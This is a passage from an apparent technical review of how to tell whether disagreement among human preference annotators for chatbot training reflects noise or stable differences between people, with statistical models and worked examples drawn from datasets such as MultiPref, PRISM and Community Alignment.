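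But the taxonomy has no category for indifference or inattention. The "errors" category covers mistakes in the responses, which annotators might overlook or weigh differently. A person with no firm view about length, who picks the long answer today and would pick the short one tomorrow, is counted under verbosity, as is someone who always wants short answers. Disagreement in that category could therefore be random or systematic. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, separate the two because a model can only learn the systematic part.

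The readers also knew that annotators had disagreed on every pair they read. Two chatbot responses usually differ in length or format, so a reader looking for a reason for the disagreement will often find one. As a control, readers could label a mixture of diverging and agreed pairs without knowing which were which. If they also found differences in verbosity in 40% of the agreed pairs, those differences would explain very little of the disagreement.

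### How much disagreement noise alone could produce

Suppose that all MultiPref annotators share one standard, that every pair has a better response by that standard, and that each annotator independently picks it with probability *p*. The chance that four annotators split is

$$P(\text{split}) = 1 - p^4 - (1-p)^4$$

If four annotators are each right 88.4% of the time, they will split on 39% of pairs, the rate in MultiPref, because a single error can break a unanimous vote. HelpSteer2's rate of 24% would require an accuracy of about 91% with three annotators or about 95% with five. These accuracies are all plausible for a tiring task, so a disagreement rate alone cannot show that preferences are mixed.

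This model is too simple to fit all the data. Two annotators with 88% accuracy would agree on 79% of pairs, which gives a kappa of 0.58, more than twice MultiPref's 0.268. But MultiPref annotators could also report ties and slight preferences, and using those options inconsistently lowers kappa without making a pair diverge. Some pairs are also harder than others. The model predicts that only about one in six of the pairs that annotators disagree on would split two against two. A much larger share would rule out a constant error rate, but it could mean only that some pairs are close calls.

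If the error rate can vary from pair to pair, vote counts cannot show whether annotators have different preferences or each choose inconsistently. Suppose that either 70% of the population always prefers A, or everyone picks A 70% of the time. Two random annotators agree equally often in both cases, and four split three to one 49% of the time in both. More annotators would give a more precise estimate of the 70% but would not distinguish the two cases.

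We also can't tell from the strength of preferences which disagreements reflect real conflicts. The 11% of MultiPref pairs with significant preferences on both sides are the best place to look for them, but we would need a second round of labels to know whether someone who calls a response significantly better today would do so again next week.

### Asking the same person twice

Repeat labelling shows a person the same pair again after a delay, without showing the earlier choice. Researchers then compare how often people repeat their own choices with how often two different people agree. Let *p* be a given person's chance of choosing A on a given pair. If the two answers are independent, that person repeats the choice with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Write *W* for the average of this within-person rate and *B* for the average agreement between two people. Then

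$$W - B = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(p)\big]$$

where the variance is across people who judge the same pair. If everyone has the same *p* on each pair, as the null hypothesis of one scoring rule plus noise requires, the variance is zero and people agree with themselves exactly as often as with others. If 70% always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, the gap is 42 points (100% − 58%), twice the variance of 0.21.

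Researchers rarely measure within-person agreement, which is how often a person gives the same item the same label again, and a single round of labels cannot show it. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported within-person agreement and met their criteria. In their own experiment, crowdworkers labelled 50 items from each of four language tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. Sixteen people finished both rounds.

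| Task | Agreement between people | Agreement within a person | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a text is offensive | 68.3% | 74.4% | 6.1 |
| Whether a text is positive, negative or objective | 63.6% | 69.2% | 5.6 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 58.6% | 72.6% | 14.0 |
| Whether an expression refers to something | 76.2% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% | 7.5 |

On every task, people disagreed with one another more often than with themselves, which suggests stable differences between people. But their own inconsistency would produce more than three quarters of the disagreement, since they disagreed with one another on 33.3% of items and with themselves on 25.8%. The gap was largest for judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task that researchers tend to regard as objective.

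These tasks were not preference comparisons, and Abercrombie and colleagues chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the 25.8% figure doesn't carry over to MultiPref. It does undermine the assumption that a person's label is fixed.

They also proposed a way to classify items. If each person labelled an item consistently but different people labelled it differently, that would suggest a subjective judgment. If people were also inconsistent with themselves, that would suggest an ambiguous item or poor-quality labels. To test this, two experts read the items and marked each as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their marks had no significant relation to the agreement rates (*p* = 0.26), and the experts barely agreed with each other on some tasks (kappas ranged from 0.02 to 0.47). The MultiPref taxonomy may have the same problem, because it also relies on experts reading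 an item and inferring why other people disagreed about it.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) contains the one small experiment on actual preference pairs, though the paper is mainly about whether people like chatbots to use remembered personal details. Participants compared pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on a profile of the participant. Ten participants came back three days later and judged the same pairs again.

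| First choice | Chose the same side again | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

People failed to repeat about a quarter of their strong preferences after only three days. Switching to "about the same" counted as a failure, so not every failure was a reversal. With 75 comparisons, the standard error of the overall rate is at least 5 percentage points, and the difference between slight and strong preferences is only about 1.4 standard errors. Even so, it is hard to treat every significant preference in MultiPref as settled.

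Each participant judged pairs made from their own queries, so there is no between-person agreement rate to compare with the 68% rate at which participants agreed with themselves. Using a rate from another dataset would be a mistake. WebGPT labelers agreed with one another 73% of the time, but they judged different pairs and ties were counted differently, so the higher rate doesn't show that people agree with others more than with themselves.

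If MultiPref's annotators relabeled 1,000 of their earlier choices, the standard error of the within-person rate would be about 1.4 points, small enough to detect a gap like the one Abercrombie and colleagues found. The delay before relabeling would need to be long enough for people to forget their answers, since remembered choices make *W* too high, but short enough that real changes of mind don't lower *W*.

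A gap would show that people differ in a lasting way, but they could again differ in how strongly they prefer an answer rather than in which answer they prefer. If half of the annotators choose A 90% of the time and the other half 60%, *W* exceeds *B* by 4.5 points even though everybody leans towards A. Finding out whether one person consistently favours a type of answer, such as short ones, requires that person's labels on many different pairs.

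### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether labels reflect preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. Their data are ratings from 0 to 100 rather than choices between two responses. PRISM participants rated chatbot responses, and 100 PluriHarms participants rated how harmful prompts were.

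The researchers looked for similar prompts rated by the same person and called the ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. This happened in 136 of 683 cases in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). The PRISM figure is hard to interpret because only 65 of the 136 cases involved the same response, and a person who rates a good answer 80 and a bad answer to the same question 40 is not being inconsistent.

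In 44 cases the prompt, response and chatbot were identical. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as "non-attitudes", where the person had no real preference, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. They attributed four to confusion or inattention and one to a real but unsettled view.

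These cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often, because the researchers selected them for having a gap of at least 15 points. The researchers also relied on their own judgment about whether anyone could have a preference about the content when they classified the cases. PRISM participants rated several responses side by side at the start of a conversation, so some scores may have depended on the other responses shown.

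A further measure, the inconsistency ratio, covers the PluriHarms ratings more broadly. For each person *a* and each theme *t*, such as privacy or self-harm, it divides the variance of that person's ratings within the theme by the variance expected in random groups of their ratings:

$$\text{Inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}^{\text{rand}}_a(t)\big]}$$

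Each theme needs at least five ratings, and the random groups contain as many ratings as the theme does. If an annotator's ratings have a variance of 450 within the privacy theme and 900 in random groups, the ratio is 0.5. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret low ratios as a sign of stable preferences and ratios near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences. The average ratio across annotators was significantly below 1.

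The ratio measures how much one person's ratings vary across different prompts. It does not compare repeated ratings of the same prompt or ratings from different people. A thoughtful person might rate a question about how a school records grades at 10 and a request for pupils' personal details at 90. Both prompts concern privacy, so this distinction raises the ratio. Someone who rated every privacy prompt at 50 without reading it would have a ratio of zero.

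Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the others did, and that the correlation between a person's ratio and their average harm rating was −0.65. They conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness. But strict annotators may instead rate nearly everything in a dangerous theme as very harmful, which leaves little room for variation, while others distinguish between mild and severe requests.

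The paper also reports that filtering out high-ratio annotators reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In an appendix simulation with five annotators per prompt, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when the researchers used only the low-ratio half and on 11 when they used only the high-ratio half. If the ratio partly measures strictness, a developer who filters by it, believing they are removing noise, would be favoring one group's standard of harm over another's.

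## Using annotator identities to measure stable differences between people

Few projects ask annotators to judge the same pair twice, but some record who gave each label, which lets researchers test whether a person's preferences are consistent across prompts. Someone who likes short answers should tend to choose the shorter response whether the prompt is about cooking, travel or tax. Mistakes and random choices don't produce this pattern. If all annotators share one standard and make independent errors, one person's last 50 choices predict their next choice no better than anyone else's would.

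Suppose there are two teams of four annotators, and each annotator judges 20 pairs of responses. In every pair, one response is written in paragraphs and the other as a list. The table shows how often each annotator chose the paragraphs.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team A | 4 | 6 | 6 | 16 | 32 of 80 |
| Team B | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 32 of 80 |

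Both teams chose paragraphs 40% of the time, so their labels look the same without names. If everyone had the same 40% chance, each person's count would average 8, with a standard deviation of 2.2. Team B's counts are all within one standard deviation of 8, but the fourth person on Team A has a count 3.7 standard deviations above 8.

### A slope for each annotator

Real pairs differ in many ways at once, so researchers use a regression. Movva and colleagues fitted a random-slope model to each of the features that their sparse autoencoder found in Community Alignment. For feature *j* and annotator *a*, the chance of choosing response A is

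$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_{ja} z_j + \gamma \ell), \qquad \beta_{ja} \sim N(\beta_j, \tau_j^2)$$

Here *z<sub>j</sub>* is how much more of the feature A has than B, in standard deviations, and *ℓ* is the difference in word count. This is an ordinary logistic regression, except that each annotator has their own coefficient, or slope, for the feature. The slopes average β<sub>*j*</sub>, and τ<sub>*j*</sub> is their standard deviation. If τ is zero, everyone responds to the feature in the same way. If β is zero and τ is large, half of the annotators like the feature and half dislike it, but a regression on the pooled labels would give a coefficient near zero, as it would if nobody cared about the feature.

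Unlike a random slope, a random intercept lets α vary between annotators, and it can capture habits such as picking whichever response comes first. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) uses a Bradley–Terry model with a random intercept for each listener's bias towards the first or second clip and random slopes for each listener's view of each speech system.

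Movva and colleagues estimated τ in two stages. They fitted a separate regression for each annotator, then compared the variance of the slopes with the variance that limited data alone would produce. For Team A, the slopes are the log-odds of choosing paragraphs: −1.39, −0.85, −0.85 and 1.39. Their variance is 1.52. With only 20 choices per person, chance would contribute about 0.28. Subtracting this leaves an estimate of 1.25 for τ², so τ is about 1.1. Team B's slopes have a variance of 0.15, less than the 0.22 expected from chance. A variance can't be negative, so the estimate of τ is zero.

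### Testing whether the spread is zero

Chance can also produce a positive estimate of τ. To check for this, researchers can fit the model twice, once with τ fixed at zero and once with τ free, and compare the log-likelihoods:

$$LR = 2\,\big[\log L(\hat\tau) - \log L(0)\big]$$

The correct 5% cutoff for this ratio is 2.71, because τ cannot be below zero. When the true spread is zero, about half of all samples vary less than expected, as Team B did, and their *LR* is exactly zero. The correct reference distribution is therefore half zeros and half chi-squared with one degree of freedom. The usual practice is to compare the ratio with the chi-squared distribution alone, which gives a cutoff of 3.84 and misses some real differences.

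That rule relies on having many annotators. With a small group, it is safer to shuffle the annotator identifiers so that each person is randomly assigned 20 of the 80 choices, recalculate the spread, and repeat this a few thousand times. Fewer than one in 1,000 shuffles would be as uneven as Team A's actual counts, and more than half would be at least as uneven as Team B's.

In both tests, a difference in prompts can look like a difference in taste. Annotators wrote their own prompts in PRISM and for much of Community Alignment. Someone who mostly asks for recipes may choose lists while someone who asks for personal advice chooses paragraphs, even if they would make the same choices on the same prompts. Researchers can avoid this problem by shuffling identifiers only among people who judged the same responses to the same prompt. This is possible in Community Alignment, where at least 10 people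 judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, but not in PRISM, where every prompt has only one annotator.

### Paragraphs and lists

In the random-slope results for Community Alignment, annotators differ much more on one feature than on any other. The table gives the five features with the largest spreads and, for contrast, one of the smallest.

| Feature | Average slope (β) | Spread (τ) | Annotators on the less common side |
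| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paragraphs instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Loose prose instead of an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Practical suggestions without ethical or systemic critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| Outdoor, nature-based activities | −0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

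Movva and colleagues estimated the 18%. The other percentages follow from the same assumption that slopes are normally distributed. They are a poor guide to how much people disagree. For example, by this measure 39% of annotators like outdoor activities more than lists of other things to do, but hardly anyone's preference is strong enough to affect their choices.

The slopes are easier to interpret as probabilities. Suppose response A scores one standard deviation higher than response B on being written in paragraphs, and the two are otherwise evenly matched. An average annotator chooses A 41% of the time. Someone whose slope is one τ higher chooses it 51% of the time, and someone whose slope is one τ lower chooses it 31% of the time.

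To check the spreads, the researchers divided annotators with at least 200 annotations into two random halves and estimated every τ again in each. The rank correlation between the halves was 0.77, so mostly the same features divided people in both. One person's slope has a standard error of roughly 2/√*n* after *n* pairs with a typical contrast, which is 0.14 for 200 pairs. The median annotator made 67 comparisons in Community Alignment and 19 in PRISM, which would give standard errors of 0.24 and 0.46. A typical PRISM annotator's slope would therefore be too uncertain to be much use, although researchers could still estimate the spread across all 1,500 people.

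The model has no term for the prompt, so some of the 0.42 could come from what people asked about. A within-prompt shuffle would show how much.

Movva and colleagues also tested whether knowing a person's preference for paragraphs over lists helps predict their choices. They fitted a shared model to the less active annotators. For each of the more active annotators, they used up to 16 conversations to adjust the slope for this feature, pulling it towards the shared value. They then predicted the person's choices in their other conversations. The adjustment improved AUC by at most 1.1%. When only a few conversations were available for the adjustment, it helped to choose those with the strongest contrast between paragraphs and lists.

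Given the estimated spread, we would expect a small gain. The Bradley–Terry model is equivalent to adding a random error with a variance of 3.29 to the reward difference before each choice. On a pair that differs by one standard deviation in this feature, the annotators' different slopes add a variance of 0.42², or 0.18, which is about a twentieth as much. A stable difference between people can be easy to detect in a big dataset but barely change any single prediction. Personalising every feature might help more, but the researchers chose formatting because it seemed safe to personalise, unlike politics.

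### Age, politics and country

Community Alignment also records annotators' age, gender, education, politics and country. Movva and colleagues compared a regression with one slope for everybody against one with a slope for each group. Preference for paragraphs varied with age, education and gender. The strongest evidence of a political difference was in preference for cultural or spiritual reflections (*p* = 1.4 × 10<sup>−13</sup>), and preference for sustainability varied with both politics and country. Movva and colleagues used only English prompts, though 66% of the dataset's comparisons are in other languages, so the country results may not represent people who would normally use a chatbot in French or Hindi.

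These *p*-values are probably too small, because neither regression has a term for the individual annotator. If two groups of 50 people, each labeling 200 pairs, were drawn from one population in which τ is 0.42, the groups' average slopes would typically differ by about 0.08 because of chance in who was recruited. A regression that treats all 20,000 labels as independent would give that difference a standard error of about 0.03, so a typical chance difference would appear to be about three standard errors from zero. Computing the *p*-values by shuffling group membership among annotators, with each person's labels kept together, would avoid this problem.

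Accounting for variation between annotators can change a conclusion. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people compared stories from reasoning models with stories from ordinary ones. When the researchers resampled only the story pairs, GPT-5 beat GPT-4o on overall preference in at least 99.9% of resamples. The difference was no longer significant when they also modelled variation between annotators.

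*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of people. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, had 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the responses. Before starting, they rated how important various qualities were to them, from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Reflecting the user's values averaged only 54, with a standard deviation of 26. So participants disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their values than about whether it should be accurate, at least when asked in the abstract. The ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons participants later gave for choosing responses.

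Participants from different groups also tended to talk about different topics. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and found that 11% of the coefficients linking identity to topic were significant, compared with the 1% expected by chance. For example, older people asked more about travel and elections, and people in every other region asked less about abortion than Americans did. This makes group differences in ratings harder to interpret, because the groups were rating answers to different questions.

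To compare preferences, the researchers ranked the 21 models using 6,669 conversations from 1,246 participants, with equal numbers of each conversation type. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall. Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. But in the same paper, the order of the top 10 models changed considerably across random samples of 100 people, so a shift of several places in a small regional group may be due to chance.

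Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. In the US sample, the most popular model was chosen only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside up to three others. This could happen even if people's tastes didn't differ. If everyone shared the same scores, and the best model led three equal rivals by 0.9 points, it would win 71% of its head-to-head comparisons but come first out of four only 45% of the time.

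### A survey of 15,000 people

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied MultiPref, made Community Alignment. They also ran a separate survey of 3,000 people in each of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India to find out whether values that vary between countries also affect what people want from a chatbot. The survey, reported in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, used two dimensions from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular values, and an emphasis on security versus self-expression.

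Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose one of four responses to each. In most sets, two responses leaned towards opposite ends of one of the two dimensions, a third was balanced, and the fourth was a default answer from Llama 3.3. The researchers scored the two leaning responses 0 and 1 and the balanced one 0.5, left out choices of the default, and averaged each person's scores on each dimension. These averages varied widely within every country, but their distributions looked similar across countries. The researchers suggest that requests for travel tips or jokes bring out fewer national differences than the World Values Survey's questions about God and abortion.

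The variation within countries is weaker evidence of stable differences than it looks, because each score rests on very few choices. The two dimensions covered 70% of the prompts, or about 14 per person, which is seven per dimension if they were split evenly. Americans chose the default response 61% of the time, leaving about three other choices per dimension. Someone who made those three choices at random would have a 30% chance of averaging below 0.2 or above 0.8. Random choice would also produce a single peak near "balanced", which is what the researchers observed. They could test for stable values by checking whether people who chose traditional responses on half of their prompts also did so on the other half.

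Averages over 3,000 people are far more precise, so the similarity between countries is better evidence. However, leaving out the default removes one large difference between countries. Italians chose it 53% of the time, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. The 26-point gap between the US and India may not reflect different values, because the default may have been better written, or translated better into some languages.

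PRISM's annotators may also differ in ways they could not show by choosing among its responses. In the survey's tests, ordinary sampling like PRISM's produced at least one response with traditional values in only 15% of sets of four. Asking the language models for four diverse responses at once, as the Community Alignment project did, raised this to 60%.

### How many dimensions do people differ on?

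If people who like paragraphs also tend to like unstructured letters, those two features reflect one underlying taste for prose. A few such dimensions might account for most of the differences between people, much as psychologists describe personality with five broad traits. One way to write this is

$$\beta_a = \mu + u_{a1} v_1 + u_{a2} v_2 + \dots + u_{aK} v_K$$

where β<sub>*a*</sub> is the list of all annotator *a*'s slopes, μ is the average person's list, each *v* is a pattern of slopes that tend to go together, and each *u* is how strongly the annotator shows that pattern. If *K* is small, a developer could place a new user with a few well-chosen questions.

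Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) report in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* that 21 categories capture more than 89% of the variation in preferences across individuals. For each of 18,319 Chatbot Arena comparisons, they asked GPT-4o to suggest why the voter preferred the winning response. This produced 4,469 distinct preferences, such as "detail" and "simplicity of language", which GPT-4o sorted into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the data. Clarity appeared in 48% of comparisons, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and conciseness in 15%.

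The 89% is the share of the 4,469 extracted preferences that belong to one of the 21 groups. It is not a share of the variance between people, because the analysis never compares one voter's choices with another's. A population of identical people who all liked clear, thorough and accurate answers would produce much the same list.

A check with human raters supports the categories as explanations. Fifty people each tried to explain strangers' choices in 20 comparisons by ticking reasons from a list. In more than 70% of cases they ticked the reason GPT-4o had given, and in 8.35% they ticked "other reasons". But the raters, like GPT-4o, already knew which response had won and had to guess why. The result suggests that a short list of reasons can explain most choices. Such a list is useful for describing a dataset, but it doesn't measure *K*. To estimate *K*, researchers would need many labels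 from each of many people, and would have to subtract the sampling error in each person's slopes before looking for patterns.

### Differences in strength with MixDPO

People who rank responses in the same order can still differ in how strongly they prefer one, and Imai and colleagues built their training method, MixDPO, around that difference. It extends direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO treats the log of how much more likely the trained model is to write a response than the original model as that response's reward. It multiplies the reward difference Δ*r* by a fixed strength β, usually 0.1. MixDPO instead draws β from a distribution and learns the distribution's shape during training:

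$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta \sim p(\beta)}\big[\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)\big]\Big]$$

The researchers tried lognormal and gamma distributions, both of which allow only positive values. They trained on PRISM, Community Alignment and HH-RLHF, and interpreted the learned variance of β as a measure of how varied each dataset's preferences are. Community Alignment generally had the highest variance, followed by PRISM. The variance fell quickly on HH-RLHF, which was consistent with their treating it as a "relatively preference homogeneous control case".

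Although the method borrows from models of differences between people, it makes no use of annotator identities. The difference from a random-slope model is clearest in the likelihoods. For annotators *a* and their labels *i*, and leaving out the other terms,

$$L_{\text{slopes}} = \prod_a \int \Big[\prod_{i \in a} \sigma(\beta z_i)\Big]\, p(\beta)\, d\beta, \qquad L_{\text{MixDPO}} = \prod_i \int \sigma(\beta\,\Delta r_i)\, p(\beta)\, d\beta$$

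In the random-slope model, all of one person's labels share a single β, so a run of similar choices by that person is evidence of a stable taste. MixDPO draws a new β for every label, so shuffling the annotator identifiers would not change its result. The variance in β could therefore come from differences between decisive and indecisive people, differences between clear and confusing prompts, or a reward function that fits some pairs badly.

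Because β is always positive, the method also can't represent people with opposite preferences. If half of the annotators love a response and half hate it, the model can only fit their labels with a reward difference near zero, as it would for indifferent people. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model disagreement about the strength of preferences, not about what counts as quality. The researchers in the speech study mentioned earlier separated the two directly by testing whether the systems' scores under one question were proportional to their scores under another, as they would be if listeners had merely chosen more consistently for one question than the other.

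The low variance for HH-RLHF is hard to interpret even as a measure of strength. The mean of β was also lower for HH-RLHF, and if the mean halves while the relative spread stays the same, the variance falls by three quarters. It would be fairer to compare the standard deviation divided by the mean. The researchers also cut prompts to 64 tokens, although prompts in the Helpful half average 162 tokens, so the model may not have received much of the text the annotators were responding to.

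The training results raise a further doubt. If β had settled at one value on HH-RLHF, MixDPO should have performed about as well as DPO. But with the gamma distribution, Pythia-2.8B's win rate against a baseline model was 58%, compared with 69% for DPO. The lognormal version did slightly better than DPO, at 72%. On PRISM, the gamma version raised the win rate from 51% to 62%, but an appendix gives 59% and 64% for what appears to be the same comparison, which would cut the gain from 11 points to 5.

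### People and instructions in HH-RLHF

Imai and colleagues describe HH-RLHF as uniform because it had only about 115 annotators, whom the project asked to judge a narrow range of values. This description is compatible with the transfer test, in which the dataset's Helpful and Harmless halves reversed each other's rankings, because that test compares two sets of instructions rather than different annotators. MixDPO also does not need a varied β to fit the two halves, because one reward function that depends on the prompt can fit both.

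A simple model shows how the two kinds of mixing combine. Let annotator *a*'s slope for refusals under instruction *t* be

$$\beta_{at} = \mu_t + u_a, \qquad u_a \sim N(0, \tau^2)$$

Suppose μ is −1 under the helpfulness instructions and +1 under the harmlessness instructions, and τ is 0.2. In a pool with equal amounts of data from each, the instructions would account for a variance of 1 and differences between people for only 0.04. The pool would be strongly mixed, although nearly all annotators with the same instructions would respond to refusals in the same way.

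Annotator identities alone would not reveal this. If everyone did half of their work under each set of instructions, each person's overall slope would be close to zero, and the estimated spread from a random-slope model that omits the instructions would be about 0.2. If each person worked under only one set, the estimate from the same model would be about 1, and a difference between tasks would be mistaken for a difference between people. Researchers therefore need to estimate τ separately for each set of instructions.

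Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the HH-RLHF annotators had similar tastes or different ones hidden by pooling, because the public release separates the Helpful and Harmless halves but doesn't identify the annotators. An anonymous number for each worker would be enough to fit the model. Zhang, Milli and colleagues note that 28 of the 115 annotators made most of the labels. With 28 prolific annotators in each half, the estimate of τ would have a standard error of about 14%, though it would describe a small group of mostly American crowdworkers.

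## Testing whether one scoring rule can fit the data

Many pools record neither who gave each label nor which project it came from. Researchers can then only check whether a single scoring rule could explain the choices. A single Bradley–Terry rule restricts the win rates on overlapping pairs, so win rates that violate the restriction show that no such rule fits. But some mixtures of preferences also satisfy the restriction, and this test cannot detect them however many labels there are. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because even unlimited data of this kind could not distinguish such a mixture from a single rule.

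### Many labels on one pair

When each person labels a pair only once, a 70% win rate for A could mean either that 70% of people always prefer A or that everyone picks A 70% of the time. Collecting single labels from more people would make the 70% estimate more precise but would not distinguish between the two.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out the full range of explanations. They count a preference for A as +1, a preference for B as −1 and no preference as 0, and assume that people with no preference toss a fair coin when they have to choose. Let μ be the average answer, α the share of answers with no preference, and τ the variance between different people's average answers, which measures lasting disagreement. Anonymous choices determine μ, but they fit every α and τ that satisfy

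$$0 \le \alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

A 70% win rate gives μ = 0.4. If nobody is indifferent, τ can be anything from 0, where everyone leans the same way, to 0.84, where people are permanently split. A 70% win rate can also occur if 60% of people choose at random and the other 40% all prefer A, since A then gets 30% from the first group and 40% from the second.

Saravanan and colleagues prove that no test on these labels can distinguish between two such explanations better than guessing. To find both τ and α, researchers would need to ask the same people twice, which would reveal τ, and let people say that they have no preference, which would reveal α.

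### Three responses and their odds

A third response gives researchers something to test. The odds of A over B are the chance that A wins divided by the chance that it loses, which under Bradley–Terry equals $e^{r(A)-r(B)}$. Going round all three pairs, each score is added once and subtracted once, so

$$\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} \times \frac{P(B \succ C)}{P(C \succ B)} \times \frac{P(C \succ A)}{P(A \succ C)} = 1$$

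Suppose two equal-sized groups label every pair. One group scores A, B and C at 3, 1 and 0, and the other scores them at 0, 3 and 1.

| | A over B | B over C | C over A | Product of odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First group | 88.1% | 73.1% | 4.7% | 1 |
| Second group | 4.7% | 88.1% | 73.1% | 1 |
| Pool | 46.4% | 80.6% | 38.9% | 2.29 |

The pool does not follow Bradley–Terry, even though each group does. A single rule that fits the pool's first two win rates predicts that C beats A 22% of the time, but the actual rate is 39%. A search for cycles in the majority vote would not detect this, because most people prefer B to A, A to C and B to C, which is a consistent order.

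If the scores are instead 3, 0 and 0 for one group and 0, 3 and 0 for the other, A and B each win half of their comparisons with each other, and each beats C 72.6% of the time. The odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A are 1, 2.65 and 1/2.65, so their product is 1. A single rule that scores A and B at 0.98 and C at 0 predicts all three win rates perfectly. The labels look as if everyone mildly preferred both A and B to C, even though half of the people strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B.

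Adding another response, D, can reveal this mixture. If the first group gives D a score of 1 and the second gives it 0, the odds of A over C, C over D and D over A multiply to 0.74.

A product other than 1 doesn't prove that people want different things, because one person's choices can also violate Bradley–Terry. Suppose someone scores the responses 4, 2 and 0 but picks at random on a tenth of comparisons through inattention. The product is 2.03, nearly as far from 1 as the product for the two groups with opposed tastes. A person could also judge A against B on length, B against C on accuracy and C against A on tone, and so prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The product can also differ from 1 when people differ only in the strength of their preferences. In the earlier example of annotators who shared one ranking but had a β of either 0.5 or 2, it is 1.53.

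The test also needs many more labels than the four per pair in MultiPref. Researchers would need about 170 independent labels on each of the three pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the product of 2.29 at the 5% significance level.

### What binary choices can recover

Rejecting a single scoring rule is easier than working out which groups are in the pool. Comparing three responses in pairs gives three win rates, but two groups involve five unknowns: two score differences for each group and the groups' relative size. With five responses, there are ten win rates and nine unknowns.

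*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proved that with five or more responses, the win rates determine both groups' scores and sizes for almost every mixture of two Bradley–Terry groups. The exceptions have measure zero, so scores drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of producing an exception. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, distinguishes this generic identifiability from strict identifiability, which allows no exceptions.

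Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that one binary choice per person is not enough to identify the distribution of preferences, even with infinitely many people. In their model, a response's score is a weighted sum of its features, and people have different weights. Their counterexample is a population in which half the people have weights β and the other half have −β. Every response then beats every other 50% of the time, as it would if nobody had any preferences.

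The two results are compatible because groups with exactly opposite scores are among the exceptions to the 2022 theorem. The counterexample shows only that some mixtures cannot be recovered from binary choices.

Opposite preferences also cancel when the groups differ in size. Suppose 60% of people have weights β and 40% have −β. On every pair, their pooled choices match those of a population where 20% have weights β and 80% choose either option with equal probability. A researcher could therefore reject a single rule and still not know whether the pool contains a large minority with opposite preferences or a large majority with no preferences. Groups with nearly opposite weights can be told apart in theory, but the differences in win rates would be so small that detecting them could take a very large number of labels.

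Chidambaram and colleagues show that asking people to choose the best of three responses solves the problem. Suppose one group scores three responses 2, 0 and −2, and an equally large group scores them −2, 0 and 2. When people compare two responses at a time, each response wins half the time. When they choose from all three, the second response wins only 12% of the time, compared with 33% if everyone chose at random, because few people in either group like it best.

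The general result, which comes from economics, holds only if the responses' features vary enough and are unrelated to people's tastes. The second condition is doubtful for LMArena and PRISM, because people write their own prompts, and someone who likes terse answers may also ask different questions.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea with simulated people of three personality types, two of which were exact opposites. Each person made one choice. Models fitted to choices between two options predicted the opposed types' preferences with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy. Using choices among three options raised both figures to 58.4%, far below the 76.0% and 77.3% for models trained with the true types and more data. Three options make the groups recoverable in principle, but one choice per person still provides very little information.

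### Adding up the misfit across many items

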